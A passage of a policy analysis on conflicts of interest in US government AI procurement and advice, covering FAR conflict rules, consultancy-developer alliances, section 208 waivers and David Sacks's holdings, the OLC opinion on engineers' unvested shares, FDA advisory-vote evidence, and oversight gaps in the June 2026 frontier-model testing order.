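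Three months later Trump ordered a rewrite of the entire FAR. Nearly all agencies adopted interim texts, but these left the conflict rules largely unchanged. GSA's version, which its senior procurement executive approved in Koses (2025), *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 9*, kept Subpart 9.5 with plain-language edits. The permanent text that the council proposed on 18 September 2026 also made no substantive change to the subpart, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), although the council had folded several other pending proposals into the rewrite. Contracting officers are therefore still applying essentially the old rules, and the improvements Congress asked for in 2022 are still pending.

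The FAR rewrite as a whole gives contracting officers more discretion. National Law Review's *FAR Council Launches “Revolutionary” Overhaul* (2026) describes a shift towards flexible, risk-based standards, including on ethics and conflicts. This could spare officers paperwork over trivial conflicts of interest, but more will depend on whether they recognise serious ones.

### Four remedies

The most thorough remedy is to avoid the conflict of interest. The agency can hire someone else, or hire the firm and bar it from later work for a fixed period. Avoidance fails when no other qualified firm exists, which is a real possibility with frontier models. A ban on later work also doesn't address money the firm already receives from a company whose product it is judging.

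An information barrier, or firewall, separates employees who see confidential material from those who prepare bids. It can work well against unequal access to information if people respect it, but it does little for impaired objectivity. Even if the team comparing AI models never speaks to the sales team, its members may know that their firm earns more if a particular model wins.

Disclosure lets officials take account of a firm's interest when they read its advice, but it fails when they know too little to judge that advice themselves. A firm must also know its own interests to disclose them, which is hard for a consultancy with thousands of clients and several technology partners.

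Finally, the agency can waive the rule. The request must be in writing and describe the extent of the conflict, and a senior official must determine that applying the rule would not be in the government's interest. This can be the right choice if the alternative is no expert help at all. But the firm still has the same reason to slant its advice, so the agency needs some way to check the work. The FAR requires officials to put the waiver in the contract file, but this is of limited use to outsiders who cannot see the file.

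### A hypothetical consultancy

Suppose an agency pays a consultancy $2 million to compare three models, A, B and C, for 50,000 employees. Each model costs $20 per employee per month, or $12 million a year, and the agency plans to buy three years of licences for $36 million. A's developer has agreed to pay the consultancy 10% of licence sales to its clients. Assume the agency follows the consultancy's recommendation.

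| Recommendation | Fee | Commission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A for everyone | $2 million | $3.6 million | $5.6 million |
| Model A for half the staff | $2 million | $1.8 million | $3.8 million |
| Model B or C | $2 million | None | $2 million |
| Buy nothing yet | $2 million | None | $2 million |

The consultancy earns $3.6 million more by recommending A for everyone than by recommending B, C or no purchase, which is 1.8 times its fee for the advice. Even a commission of about 5.6% would match the fee. The consultancy also earns more by recommending more licences, so officials should worry about its estimate of how many employees need the model as well as its choice of model.

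The FAR's restriction on evaluating one's own offers would clearly apply if the consultancy were itself bidding to resell A. Here the developer makes the offer and the consultancy earns a commission, so the restriction does not literally apply. The general principle about biased judgment still does, and a contracting officer who knew about the commission would have good grounds to treat it as a significant conflict.

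She would need a different rule if the consultancy's report came before any company had made an offer. If the report led directly, predictably and without delay to the work statement, the consultancy would normally be barred from supplying the system or related services, such as installing it. That ban might not cover the commission, because collecting a percentage is not obviously the same as supplying a system.

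Neither a firewall nor disclosure would change any figure in the table. The agency could hire a consultancy with no such agreement, or require this one to give up its commission on the agency's purchases, so that every recommendation would be worth the same $2 million to it. The second option is cheaper but less complete, because the consultancy would still want to please a partner that pays it commission on other clients' purchases. If the agency had to grant a waiver, its own staff could score the models' answers without knowing which model produced them. The consultancy could still favour A through its choice of questions, so somebody else should choose those.

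### Alliances between consultancies and developers

Partnerships between consultancies and developers are common and public. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced multi-year "Frontier Alliances" with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini. The consultancies work alongside OpenAI's engineers to help customers plan, install and expand their use of Frontier. Frontier is OpenAI's platform for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with limited supervision.

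OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told CNBC that the company turned to consultancies because they already had deep relationships with the businesses it wanted to reach, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI Signs Frontier Alliances with Four Major Consultancies*. The consultancies gain too. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said in a statement quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini* (2026) that transformation "requires more than great models". The other requirements she listed, including data, security and change management, broadly match what Accenture sells.

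A consultancy can have a stake in a recommendation without earning a commission on it. If a client adopts a platform that the consultancy's staff already know how to install, the consultancy is well placed to win the installation work, which may be worth more than a commission on the licences. An agency that asks only about commissions could miss this interest.

Quinn reported in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI* that all four firms had earlier deals with OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic and Mistral. Ties to several developers give a firm less reason to favour one of them, but it still has a stake in whether the client buys anything. In the hypothetical, a consultancy with a 10% commission from every developer would earn $3.6 million whichever model it recommended, and no commission if it advised the agency to wait. If model B cost $30 a month instead of $20,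 recommending it would earn the consultancy $5.4 million, giving it a reason to prefer the more expensive model.

The four alliances are aimed mainly at businesses, but the same consultancies also work for governments. Accenture has a subsidiary for US federal work, and McKinsey, BCG and Capgemini have public-sector practices. In 2024 Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. One early user was the District of Columbia's health department, which wanted a chatbot to answer questions about its programmes. Helping a government use a partner's product is ordinary business when the government knows about the partnership, and none of this shows that any of the four firms has slanted its advice to an agency. But an agency hiring one of them to compare models should ask what the firm earns from each developer, including from installing its products.

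### Faculty

Faculty, a British AI company, did safety work for the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and also sold AI services to public bodies and companies. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that Faculty resold other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and had worked on AI for military drones. Faculty replied that it helped its defence partners build safer and more robust systems, had rigorous ethical policies, and followed the Ministry of Defence's AI guidelines.

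The reply is relevant to whether Faculty should work on drones, but Faculty's resale of OpenAI's models is more directly relevant to procurement, because the institute tests those models. Whether there was a conflict depends on what Faculty did for the institute. Faculty would have much more opportunity to favour OpenAI when scoring its model against a rival's than when researching how criminals might misuse chatbots in general. There is no evidence that Faculty's commercial work affected its findings.

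In January 2026 Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, which had about 400 employees, for an undisclosed price (Bloomberg, *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push*, 2026). It completed the purchase on 16 March, three weeks after OpenAI announced its alliances, and made Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, its own chief technology officer (Accenture, 2026). Faculty's new owner is much larger, has many more clients and has a multi-year partnership with OpenAI.

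So a conflict check made at the start of a contract can become outdated even if the contractor does nothing wrong. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 deals with this better than the current American rules. It requires public bodies to prepare a conflicts assessment for each purchase the Act covers and to keep it under review. The FAR mostly directs contracting officers to find and resolve conflicts before award. The January 2025 proposal would have required repeated disclosures, bringing the United States closer to the British approach.

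### Officials who join a contractor

Conflicts can also arise when an official moves to a company that has just won a contract. The Procurement Integrity Act bars former officials from taking pay from a contractor for one year if they played certain roles in a contract worth more than $10 million. The ban covers, among others, the official who chose the winner, members of the evaluation board, the contracting officer, the programme manager and anyone who personally decided to make the award. The year runs from the official's service in that role or from the decision. During that year, the former official may still work for a division or affiliate of the contractor that does not provide the same or similar products or services.

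A recent case at the Department of Homeland Security, involving desktop support rather than AI, shows how much depends on those roles. FedScoop's *The revolving door for tech officials at Trump’s DHS* reports that in September 2025 the department awarded a five-year, $983 million contract to a subsidiary of CACI International, which had 30 competitors. Less than two months later, Chris Granger, the deputy head of the office the contract served, left to join CACI.

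CACI called any connection between the award and Granger's government job "non-existent". It said that it had reviewed the department's ethics memorandum and confirmed that he had no part in the decision, and that he works in a different part of its business. Jerry McGinn, a procurement specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told FedScoop that a chief information officer and deputy would probably take part in such a decision. The experts and lawyers FedScoop consulted did not say the move was illegal. Neither Granger nor the department commented.

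McGinn's point makes the timing look worse, but it would not be enough to trigger the pay ban, because a senior official can discuss a purchase in meetings without holding any of the listed roles. If CACI is right that Granger had no role in the decision, the ban did not apply to him, however large the contract was.

FedScoop also reported on Dave Larrimore, who had served as the department's chief AI officer, among other posts. He joined Amivero, a technology contractor, in April 2025, the month he left government. Some months later the department awarded the company more money than ever before. Most of Amivero's contracts there involved Login.gov, a government sign-in service. It is unclear whether Larrimore dealt with the company on any purchase. Neither he nor Amivero responded to FedScoop.

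Another part of the Act applies to officials who are still in their jobs. If an official is working personally and substantially on a competitive procurement and a bidder contacts them about a job, they must report the contact and either reject the offer or withdraw from the procurement. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* (2025) noted that, under the interim FAR text of September 2025, broad technical work unconnected with a particular purchase generally does not count as personal and substantial participation. Someone who wrote an agency's general standard for testing AI would therefore probably not be covered if a bidder contacted them about a job, even if the standard later helped that bidder win.

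The pay ban also does not cover consultants. A consultancy employee who compared the bids could join the winning bidder the following week without breaking it, because she was never an official. The FAR does require contractors to collect disclosures of personal interests and signed confidentiality agreements from employees who do certain sensitive procurement work. These requirements protect the information she saw, but she could still have favoured a future employer.

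The best figures on how many officials make such moves are for defence and come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Its latest count, published in September 2021, found that 14 large contractors employed more than 1,700 senior and acquisition officials in 2019 who had recently left the Pentagon, according to *1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense Contractors, Report Finds* (2021). An earlier GAO study found 2,435 such people at 52 contractors in 2006, according to Government Executive's *GAO* (2008). More than 400 of them might have worked on contracts related to their old jobs, and at least nine might have worked on the same contracts they once oversaw.

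GAO looked at 38 fewer companies in the later study, so the lower total does not mean that fewer officials were moving. Most of the moves may have been proper. Because both studies covered major defence contractors, they cannot show how often officials who buy or test frontier AI go on to work for its developers.

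## Personal financial interests: sale, recusal and waivers

An official who owns part of a company can favour it even if she never goes to work there. The main US law on this, 18 U.S.C. § 208, makes it a crime for executive branch employees to work on government matters that affect their own finances. It also covers special government employees (SGEs), paid or unpaid. Someone with a conflict can sell the interest, stay out of the decision (recusal) or get written permission to take part (a waiver).

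### What section 208 prohibits

An employee breaks the law only if she participates "personally and substantially". She can do so without making the final decision, for example by making a recommendation or supervising the subordinate who writes it, as the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) explains in its *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026). Purely clerical work, such as forwarding a file, does not count.

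She must also be working on a "particular matter", which means a decision or action focused on specific people or companies, or on a small and identifiable class of them. A contract, a licence application and a lawsuit all involve named parties. A rule for every maker of advanced AI chips names no company but concerns an identifiable class, so it is a particular matter of general application. A strategy for the whole economy is usually too broad to be a particular matter, and an official may then work on it whatever she owns. Much early advice on AI policy is this broad, so section 208 often restricts advisers least at the stage when they can do most to set the direction.

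Finally, the matter must have a direct and predictable effect on her finances, and she must know about the interest. Office of Government Ethics (OGE) regulations require a close causal link between the decision and the effect, and a real possibility of gain or loss, but the amount can be tiny. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or an outside employer count as her own.

CREW's complaint shows how hard these terms can be to apply. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), promoted the US Tech Force in a December 2025 interview and named the brokerage company Robinhood among its roughly 25 corporate partners. In June 2026 he reported selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of Robinhood shares. CREW asked OPM's inspector general to find out whether he had worked on the partnership while he owned the shares. An OPM spokesperson said the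 ethics review at his confirmation had not required him to sell, because OPM had no financial relationship with the company.

That reply does not settle the matter, because section 208 concerns a decision's effect on the company's value, which an agency can change without paying the company. But while choosing the partners was probably a particular matter, it is hard to trace a direct effect from a programme for about 1,000 technologists to the share price of a large company. The complaint may be stronger under a separate ethics rule on impartiality, which covers situations where a reasonable person would question an official's motives. These are allegations, most of which CREW phrased as questions.

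### An adviser with $40,000 in shares

OGE exempts small holdings from section 208, because otherwise few people with savings could work for the government. As the regulations stood in 2025, an employee could work on a matter involving named parties if she and her immediate family owned no more than $15,000 of publicly traded shares in those parties. For a matter of general application, the limits were $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together.

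Suppose an adviser who is an SGE owns $40,000 of shares in a chipmaker, and officials ask for her help with export policy.

| What officials ask about | Type of matter | Limit on her shares | Can she advise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall economic strategy towards China | Too broad to be a particular matter | None | Yes |
| A rule on exports of advanced AI chips | General application | $25,000 in one company, $50,000 in all | No |
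| The chipmaker's application to export to one customer | Named parties | $15,000 | No |

The export rule affects a small group of companies, and a chipmaker that can sell to more countries can expect more revenue, so the effect is direct and predictable. She could advise on the rule if she sold $15,000 of her shares and kept the remaining $25,000. If the price then rose by 4%, her holding would be worth $26,000 and she would have to stop advising or sell more shares. To work on the company's own application, she would need to reduce her holding to $15,000.

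The exemptions can produce odd results. If the rule raised the chipmaker's share price by 5%, she would gain only $2,000 on her original $40,000, but the law would still bar her from taking part. A colleague with $1 million in a diversified mutual fund could take part, even if the same chipmaker made up 7% of the fund, giving him a $70,000 stake in it. OGE exempts diversified funds of any size because their investors have little reason to care about a single company, but that reasoning gets weaker when a few AI companies make up much of the stock market.

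The small-holding exemptions also require that the shares trade publicly. A $5,000 stake in a private AI start-up therefore does not qualify, even though $25,000 of Nvidia shares can. This matters a great deal for venture capitalists, because most of their holdings are private and hard to sell.

### Two tests for a waiver

An adviser whose holdings exceed the limits can ask for a waiver before she takes part. Under the ordinary test, in section 208(b)(1), the official who appointed her must find that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. The factors the official may consider under OGE's regulations include the dollar gain or loss she could expect, the size of the holding compared with her total assets, the importance of her role and the sensitivity of the matter.

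Congress wrote a looser test for SGEs on advisory committees. Under section 208(b)(3), the appointing official reviews the person's financial disclosure report and certifies that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. The official can certify this even if the financial interest is large. If only a few people understand how to make an advanced chip, and all of them own shares in chipmakers, this test lets the government get advice from one of them. It also lets an official who wants a particular adviser overstate the committee's need for that person.

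Under either test, the person granting the waiver may be the same person who wanted the adviser. Agencies consult OGE, but it cannot veto the waiver.

### What David Sacks sold and kept

An adviser with a narrow job may be able to recuse without giving up much work. Recusal would have been almost useless for David Sacks because his whole job at the White House was to advise on AI and digital assets, the two industries in which he had invested heavily. He therefore sold investments and obtained waivers.

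Sacks said he sold all his bitcoin and other cryptocurrency before the administration began. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of digital-asset investments, at least $85 million of which belonged to him personally, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to OGE that the Senate Banking Committee published in May 2025. He kept stakes in private companies that were harder to sell. The largest were in BitGo, which stores digital assets for customers, and Lightning Labs, which develops software for bitcoin payments. These stakes made up about 2.5% and 1.1% of his total assets, respectively, Fortune (2025) reported.

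The White House granted Sacks his first waiver on 5 March 2025. It covered "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital-asset industry, as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. Sacks could therefore help write rules for the whole industry, but the waiver did not permit him to work on a matter in which BitGo was a named party. The White House accepted that his work could affect the value of his investments, but reasoned that his remaining stakes in private digital-asset companies, at less than 3.8% of his investment assets, were too small to compromise him.

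The White House did not publish the total value of Sacks's investment assets, so the dollar value of the 3.8% is uncertain. In a commentary that December, Fortune (2025) put his net worth at an estimated $2 billion. If his investment assets were worth about that much, 3.8% would be $76 million. This is only a rough upper figure, since net worth and investment assets are not the same. Still, Sacks could work on digital-asset rules with a stake perhaps a thousand times larger than the $40,000 in chip shares that would require the other adviser to stay away from an export rule.

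Considering the percentage of an adviser's wealth at stake makes some sense, since losing $40,000 could ruin one person's retirement and barely affect another's finances. But few people are indifferent to a possible gain of several million dollars just because they are already rich, so the assessment should also include the expected gain in dollars.

Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law regulating stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a constant price, usually one dollar. After it passed, BitGo advertised its service as a perfect fit for the new rules, and in September it filed to sell shares to the public. Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, a stake worth more than $130 million at a 2023 valuation, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo.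 That may well be true, but a matter of general application, such as a law, can help every company in a class without naming any of them.

The second waiver covered AI. Axios (2025) reported that the White House posted it online on 13 June 2025, although The New York Times dates it to March. By then Sacks was selling his stakes in the largest AI developers and cloud companies, including xAI, Meta and Amazon. According to a White House statement quoted by The New York Times, he had sold or begun selling "over 99 percent" of the stakes that might create a conflict.

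This figure covers only the holdings that White House lawyers had identified as possible conflicts, and it includes sales that were not yet finished. It does not mean that Sacks sold 99% of his technology investments, or even 99% of his investments in companies that use AI. For example, an investor might have $100 million in large AI developers and $50 million in 400 software start-ups. If he sells $99.5 million of the first group and the lawyers leave out the second, he has sold 99.5% of the holdings identified as conflicts but still owns $50 million of start-ups, many of which may soon be selling AI.

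### How the Times counted 449 AI investments

In November 2025 the Times reported, based on Sacks's financial disclosures, that he had kept 708 technology investments, directly or through Craft, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. One waiver had labelled 11 holdings as AI interests. The Times added 438 companies that the filings listed as software or hardware makers but that promoted AI products or services. Of those 438 companies, 41 had "AI" in their names.

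The classification of Palantir shows why the two counts differed so much. The White House listed it as "software as a service", while the company's own website offered "A.I.-Powered Automation for Every Decision". In the waiver, the White House said that many of the software companies did not currently use AI in their core business in any material way, but many were likely to do so at some point. That is a poor reason to leave them out, because a policy that makes AI cheaper or less regulated can raise the value of a company that adopts it later.

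The Times' method was broad, however. By 2025 many software companies advertised some AI feature, and AI policy does not affect a payroll company with a chatbot in the way it affects xAI. A count also treats small and large stakes equally. The disclosures gave no values for the remaining stakes or dates for the sales, so the Times could show that Sacks had many relevant investments but could not calculate how much he stood to gain.

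Some of the links between Sacks's work and his portfolio were fairly weak. He negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Analysts thought Nvidia might earn up to $200 billion from it, but Hoffman said none of Sacks's holdings benefited. The AI Action Plan encouraged the production of autonomous drones, and Sacks had a stake in the defence company Anduril, which later won a $159 million Army contract for night-vision goggles. Anduril said it was already working with the Army before the plan. A policy that helps the whole industry can still benefit someone invested in hundreds of its companies, but these two deals are not strong evidence of that.

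Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, created a conflict that selling shares would not have addressed, because the podcast was his own business and its value depended partly on his access to the president. *All-In* planned to be the only host of the July 2025 event where Trump unveiled the Action Plan, and asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events. Two people told the Times that Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, stepped in to add a second host. Hoffman said that the reception never took place and that *All-In* lost money on the event.

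### Sacks's defence and his critics

Sacks called the Times article a "nothing burger" in a post on X and said he had refuted its accusations in detail over five months (Ha, 2025, *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*). On his podcast, he said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments at a substantial cost to himself. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said he had stayed out of any matter that could affect his finances until he had sold the conflicting interest or received a waiver.

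His complaint about the cost is plausible. Regular federal employees who have to sell assets can ask OGE for a certificate that postpones capital gains tax if they reinvest in approved assets, but SGEs are not eligible. He also missed any later rise in the value of what he sold. But we cannot tell from the cost of selling some assets whether he was likely to gain from the ones he kept.

Fortune's commentary made a more general case for Sacks. It asked whether readers would prefer AI policy to come from an investor with more than a decade in technology or from an elderly senator who didn't know how Facebook made money. It argued that someone so wealthy was unlikely to have come to Washington mainly for personal gain, though it conceded that Sacks and his friends would naturally profit if he did the job well. The comparison with the senator leaves out technically skilled people who don't have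 investments in hundreds of technology companies. The White House could also have given Sacks a narrower job, or had someone without such investments review his advice.

Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, was much harsher. After reading the digital-asset waiver, she told TechCrunch, "This is graft", according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*. In *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, she called both documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance.

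The comparison fairly describes the effect, since a valid waiver makes legal what would otherwise be a crime. But Congress deliberately created that power, so the waivers' breadth alone does not show they were improper. Clark's complaint about the analysis is stronger, because OGE's regulations tell officials to consider the money an employee might gain, and the published figures gave percentages without the amounts. Her claim that the waivers were meant to let Sacks profit is about motive, which the documents cannot prove.

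Sacks also said OGE had approved his waivers and concluded that his firm's investments gave him no conflict. This goes further than the digital-asset waiver, in which the White House said it had consulted OGE as the law required but that the decision was ultimately its own. Trump had fired OGE's Senate-confirmed director about a month earlier. Warren asked whether the consultation came before or after the dismissal and what OGE had recommended. She also noted that Sacks had not answered a letter she sent him in March.

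Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven colleagues opened a wider inquiry in September 2025, mainly about the 130-day limit, but it does not appear to have produced a public finding. None of the eight belonged to the Republican majority, so they could ask Sacks for records but not compel him to provide them. Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury also introduced the SEER Act. According to Warren's office, the bill would have required OGE to agree before the White House could issue the waivers, made Sacks's financial disclosure public and forced him to recuse himself from more matters. Requiring OGE's agreement is probably the most useful of these changes, because it would give part of the decision to an office that had not recruited the adviser. It would be less useful if the president could still replace the head of OGE at will.

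### Which rules follow Sacks to PCAST

Sacks left the White House staff in March 2026 but remained co-chair of the advisory council PCAST. Section 208 still binds him if he serves there as an SGE, but not if he serves as an industry representative. According to the Knight Institute's *Waiver of the Application of Conflict of Interest Laws*, the government treated members of an earlier presidential commission, on strategic nuclear forces, as SGEs and decided they needed waivers.

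If he is an SGE, his old waivers may not be enough, because the White House wrote them for his job as special advisor and a new appointment would normally require a new determination. The official making that determination could apply the looser test and certify that PCAST's need for him outweighs the conflict.

Whether section 208 applies also depends on the subject of the advice. PCAST's report for the Super Intelligence Force covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control". A general discussion of how AI might help terrorists is probably too broad for section 208, but a recommendation about what the handful of frontier developers must do before releasing a model is much more likely to be a particular matter of general application. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Sacks praised cutting the government's voluntary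 review period from 90 days to 30 because it would let "our AI labs" take part without delaying new models. Section 208 would probably cover advice to PCAST on a question that specific.

Other members could have the same problem. When a committee discusses a matter of general application, OGE exempts some interests that come from an SGE's outside job, as long as the matter does not affect the employer differently from the rest of its class. The exemption does not cover shares in the employer. If Jensen Huang serves as an SGE, his job at Nvidia might not prevent him from advising on a rule for all chipmakers, but his Nvidia shares would, unless he had a waiver.

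### Keeping unvested shares while in government

Engineers who join the government from a technology company often have a smaller version of Sacks's problem. Much of their pay comes as restricted stock units, which are shares the company promises to hand over, or "vest", in instalments while the employee stays. An engineer who resigns to join the US Tech Force could lose shares she has been earning for years.

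In March 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, advised that such engineers can generally keep the shares if they take unpaid leave instead of resigning. The office's opinion, *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026), concerns section 209, which forbids outsiders to pay regular federal employees for their government work and makes both the payer and the recipient liable. The office did not decide whether the shares would create a conflict under section 208, because OPM had asked it to assume that every engineer would stay out of matters affecting her company.

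It based its answer on a hypothetical employee of "Company A", a large, publicly traded technology company. In December 2024 the company awards her stock units that vest every quarter for three years. She begins a year in government in January 2026, so four of the twelve instalments vest while she is a federal employee. If the whole award is worth $600,000, she receives $200,000 of shares that year, probably more than her federal salary.

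The legal test is whether there is an "intentional, direct link" between the shares and her government service. The Office of Legal Counsel considers six factors: the dealings between the company and the agency, the employee's power to help the company, the company's stated intention, any other evidence of its motive, whether people outside government get the same benefit, and whether the company distributes it on a basis unrelated to government service.

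Most of these factors supported the same conclusion in the hypothetical. The company had fixed the amount and the dates before anyone discussed a government job, and the shares would vest in the same way if the engineer took leave to care for a baby. She would work on discrete technical projects and would not make policy. The office had earlier allowed a Stanford University employee to keep a subsidised mortgage during government service, because Stanford gave the same benefit to staff who took approved leave for other reasons.

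The permission has limits. A company that granted an employee new shares at its own discretion shortly before or after nominating her for the Tech Force would look much more like it was paying for her government service. The office therefore advised companies to make any discretionary awards before they start deciding whom to nominate. It also warned against offering better benefits for government leave than for comparable leave. Providing 13 months of health insurance only to employees who join the government, for example, could be a problem.

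OPM argued that almost anyone it would want from the private sector has substantial deferred pay, and that making recruits forfeit it "would be unworkable". This is a strong practical argument, because the engineer has already earned her shares and the government cannot match their value. A rule that makes her give up $200,000 would select for people who are already rich, very committed to public service or too junior to have many shares.

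Cynthia Brown, CREW's senior ethics counsel, asked why the government was replacing its existing workforce with people "who may still be beholden to an outside employer" (Nextgov/FCW, *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026). Part of the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion gives her some support. The office reasoned that the shares were lawful partly because the company used them to reward past work and keep valuable staff for the long term. That helps to show that the company is not paying for government service, but it also means that the engineer keeps receiving shares only while she works for the company.

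The arrangement depends heavily on recusal. Because the engineer is still formally an employee of Company A, section 208 treats the company's interests as hers, even if her own shares are worth very little. She could repair an agency's payment system with little risk of a conflict. But if the agency were choosing among models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, an engineer on leave from any of the four would have to recuse herself, even though she might understand the products best. The government gets her general skills but often cannot use her knowledge of the market she came from.

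It is also least clear how the opinion applies to people closest to frontier AI. The office did not analyse the more complicated pay of senior executives, or the stock units of start-ups, which grant stock partly to save cash and often have less settled leave policies. Unlike the publicly traded Company A, OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held when the opinion came out. It is unclear whether companies of their size would count as start-ups for this purpose.

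### Whether conflicts change advice

All these rules assume that money can affect advice. Some of the best evidence for this comes from drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about drugs, such as whether a drug is safe enough to approve, and records how each member voted. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), the health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter compared those votes with the members' declared financial interests. She studied 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011.

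She compared members with financial ties to members with none, using a statistical model to adjust for other differences. Her results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The last column here converts them into the chance that a member with ties would side with the company seeking approval, if a member without ties had a 50% chance of doing so.

| Member's financial tie | Odds ratio | Chance of a favourable vote |
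|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50% |
| To the drug's sponsor only | 1.49 | About 60% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16, not statistically significant | About 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | About 83% |

Members with a tie to one company voted noticeably more favourably, and those on that company's advisory board voted far more favourably. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its rivals did not vote in a clearly different way from members with no ties, but the estimate is uncertain, and multiple ties could still have a modest effect.

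The study also cannot fully separate influence from selection. A company might put a doctor on its advisory board because she already believes in its drugs, and she would have voted for them anyway. The FDA had kept some people with serious conflicts off the committees, and the votes might have been different if they had taken part.

The difference between one tie and several probably carries over to AI purchasing. When an agency chooses between Claude and ChatGPT, an adviser on leave from OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer ChatGPT, while an investor with similar stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic has much less reason to prefer either. The effect of advisory boards is also a reason not to look only at shares, because an unpaid adviser to a developer may feel loyal to it without owning any.

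Ties to several drug companies may partly cancel out, because approving one drug can hurt its competitors. This applies much less to general AI policy. A government decision not to require safety reviews spares most AI developers and investors a cost, and an investor with 449 AI-related stakes may have more reason to support it than an investor with one. Sacks's many holdings could make him fairly neutral between two chatbots but still give him a financial interest in how AI is regulated.

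The two settings also differ in how much one person's opinion counts. In Pham-Kanter's data, FDA committees cast an average of about 13 votes on each question, so a single slanted vote rarely decided the result, and she could count such votes afterwards. When Sacks called Trump about the May 2026 order on model reviews, there were no other votes to offset his opinion.

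## Outside experts in the testing of frontier models

Outside experts who help the US government judge frontier models have no forum comparable to an FDA advisory committee, whose outside experts usually meet in public and vote on the record. The main American process for testing models before release comes from Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, and most of what the process produces is classified or unpublished.

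The order was largely a response to Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. About 50 of them, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, used it to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to R&D World (2026), and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. An attacker with the same model could have exploited those flaws, so officials wanted to see such models before other people did.

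### How a test runs under the June order

Suppose a developer finishes a model in August and wants to give it to selected partners on 1 October. It can ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking skills exceed a secret threshold. If so, the developer can give agencies access from 1 September, 30 days before the release to partners, and it and the government choose those partners together. The order sets no timetable for the later public release.

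| Step | Who judges | Who advises | What the order makes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the test and setting the threshold | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) build it; the NSA director decides | Several White House officials and the Commerce Department | Nothing; the benchmarking process is classified |
| Deciding whether a model is covered | The NSA director, on the usual reading | The national cyber director, the president's science assistant, CISA's director and other Pentagon officials | Nothing |
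| Examining the model for up to 30 days | No single agency | The developer, which supplies the model | Nothing |
| Choosing trusted partners | The developer and the government together | Nobody named | No criteria and no list |

The White House text is slightly unclear about the second step. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director just after a phrase about setting the threshold, which could mean that he only sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean that he also decides which models cross the threshold. That reading is more practical, since the order gives nobody else the job.

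On that reading, the same official sets the standard and applies it, and the Federation objects that no outsider with the necessary expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. The test might, for example, include flaws described in the model's training data, which would make the model look more capable than it is, or omit a kind of attack that nobody at the agency had thought of.

The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because publishing them could show adversaries which attacks it can detect, as Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. But it could still publish how many models it had tested, how many were covered and how it checks its own test without revealing the questions. The order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

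The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres work mainly for the government under agreements that restrict other business, so they do not depend on money from the developers and have no stake in whether a model is covered. However, they might hesitate to embarrass the government, their main customer. The Pentagon would choose the assessors, and they would be checking the work of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

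### What developers helped to design

The order tells agencies to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers", so the companies whose models are tested help set the terms of testing. This is hard to avoid entirely, because agencies need to know how a developer can safely give them access to an unreleased model. The order does not give academics or independent evaluators a similar role, and it mentions researchers only as people with whom agencies may share assessments.

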